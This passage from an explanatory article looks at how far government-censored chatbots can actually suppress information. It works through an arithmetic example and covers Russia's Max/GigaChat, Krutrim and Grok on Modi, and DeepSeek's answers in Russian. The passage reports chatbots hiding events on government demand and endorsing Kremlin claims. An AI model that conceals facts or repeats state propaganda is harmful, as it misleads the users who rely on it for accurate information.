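A censored chatbot has little effect on people who use a different one. Indians who couldn't get an answer about Modi from Krutrim could ask Grok, which told one user that Modi had been "slammed for dodging accountability", according to DW.

Suppose 30 percent of the people curious about an event ask a domestic chatbot that hides it nine times in ten, and the rest ask foreign chatbots that describe it. If everyone asks once, the domestic chatbot keeps the event from 27 percent of these people. A perfect filter would raise that share to only 30 percent. If the government instead blocked enough foreign chatbots that 80 percent of people used the domestic one, the original filter would keep the event from 72 percent.

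The Russian government required phone sellers to preinstall Max, a national messaging app with GigaChat built in, from September 2025, while it blocked calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes a campaign of internet censorship that escalated through 2025 and 2026. Because blocking is costly and unpopular, its use suggests that officials do not think compliant chatbots are enough.

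Western sanctions and regulations also limit Russians' access to Western models, and Chinese models have partly filled the gap. Colville and colleagues cite a Russian firm's estimate that Chinese models are the most widely deployed in the country. In Meduza's comparison, DeepSeek's answers to Russian speakers included statements that people often describe Russia's political system as authoritarian or hybrid, and that Navalny's supporters blamed the authorities for his death. DeepSeek even generated a description of the killings of June 1989 in response to a question in Russian.

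DeepSeek is an imperfect substitute for a free press. In Policy Genome's test a year later, it endorsed Kremlin claims in two of its seven answers in Russian. But Chinese developers have little reason to protect the Russian government's secrets, so a Russian who asks DeepSeek about the war will probably learn more than one who asks Alice.
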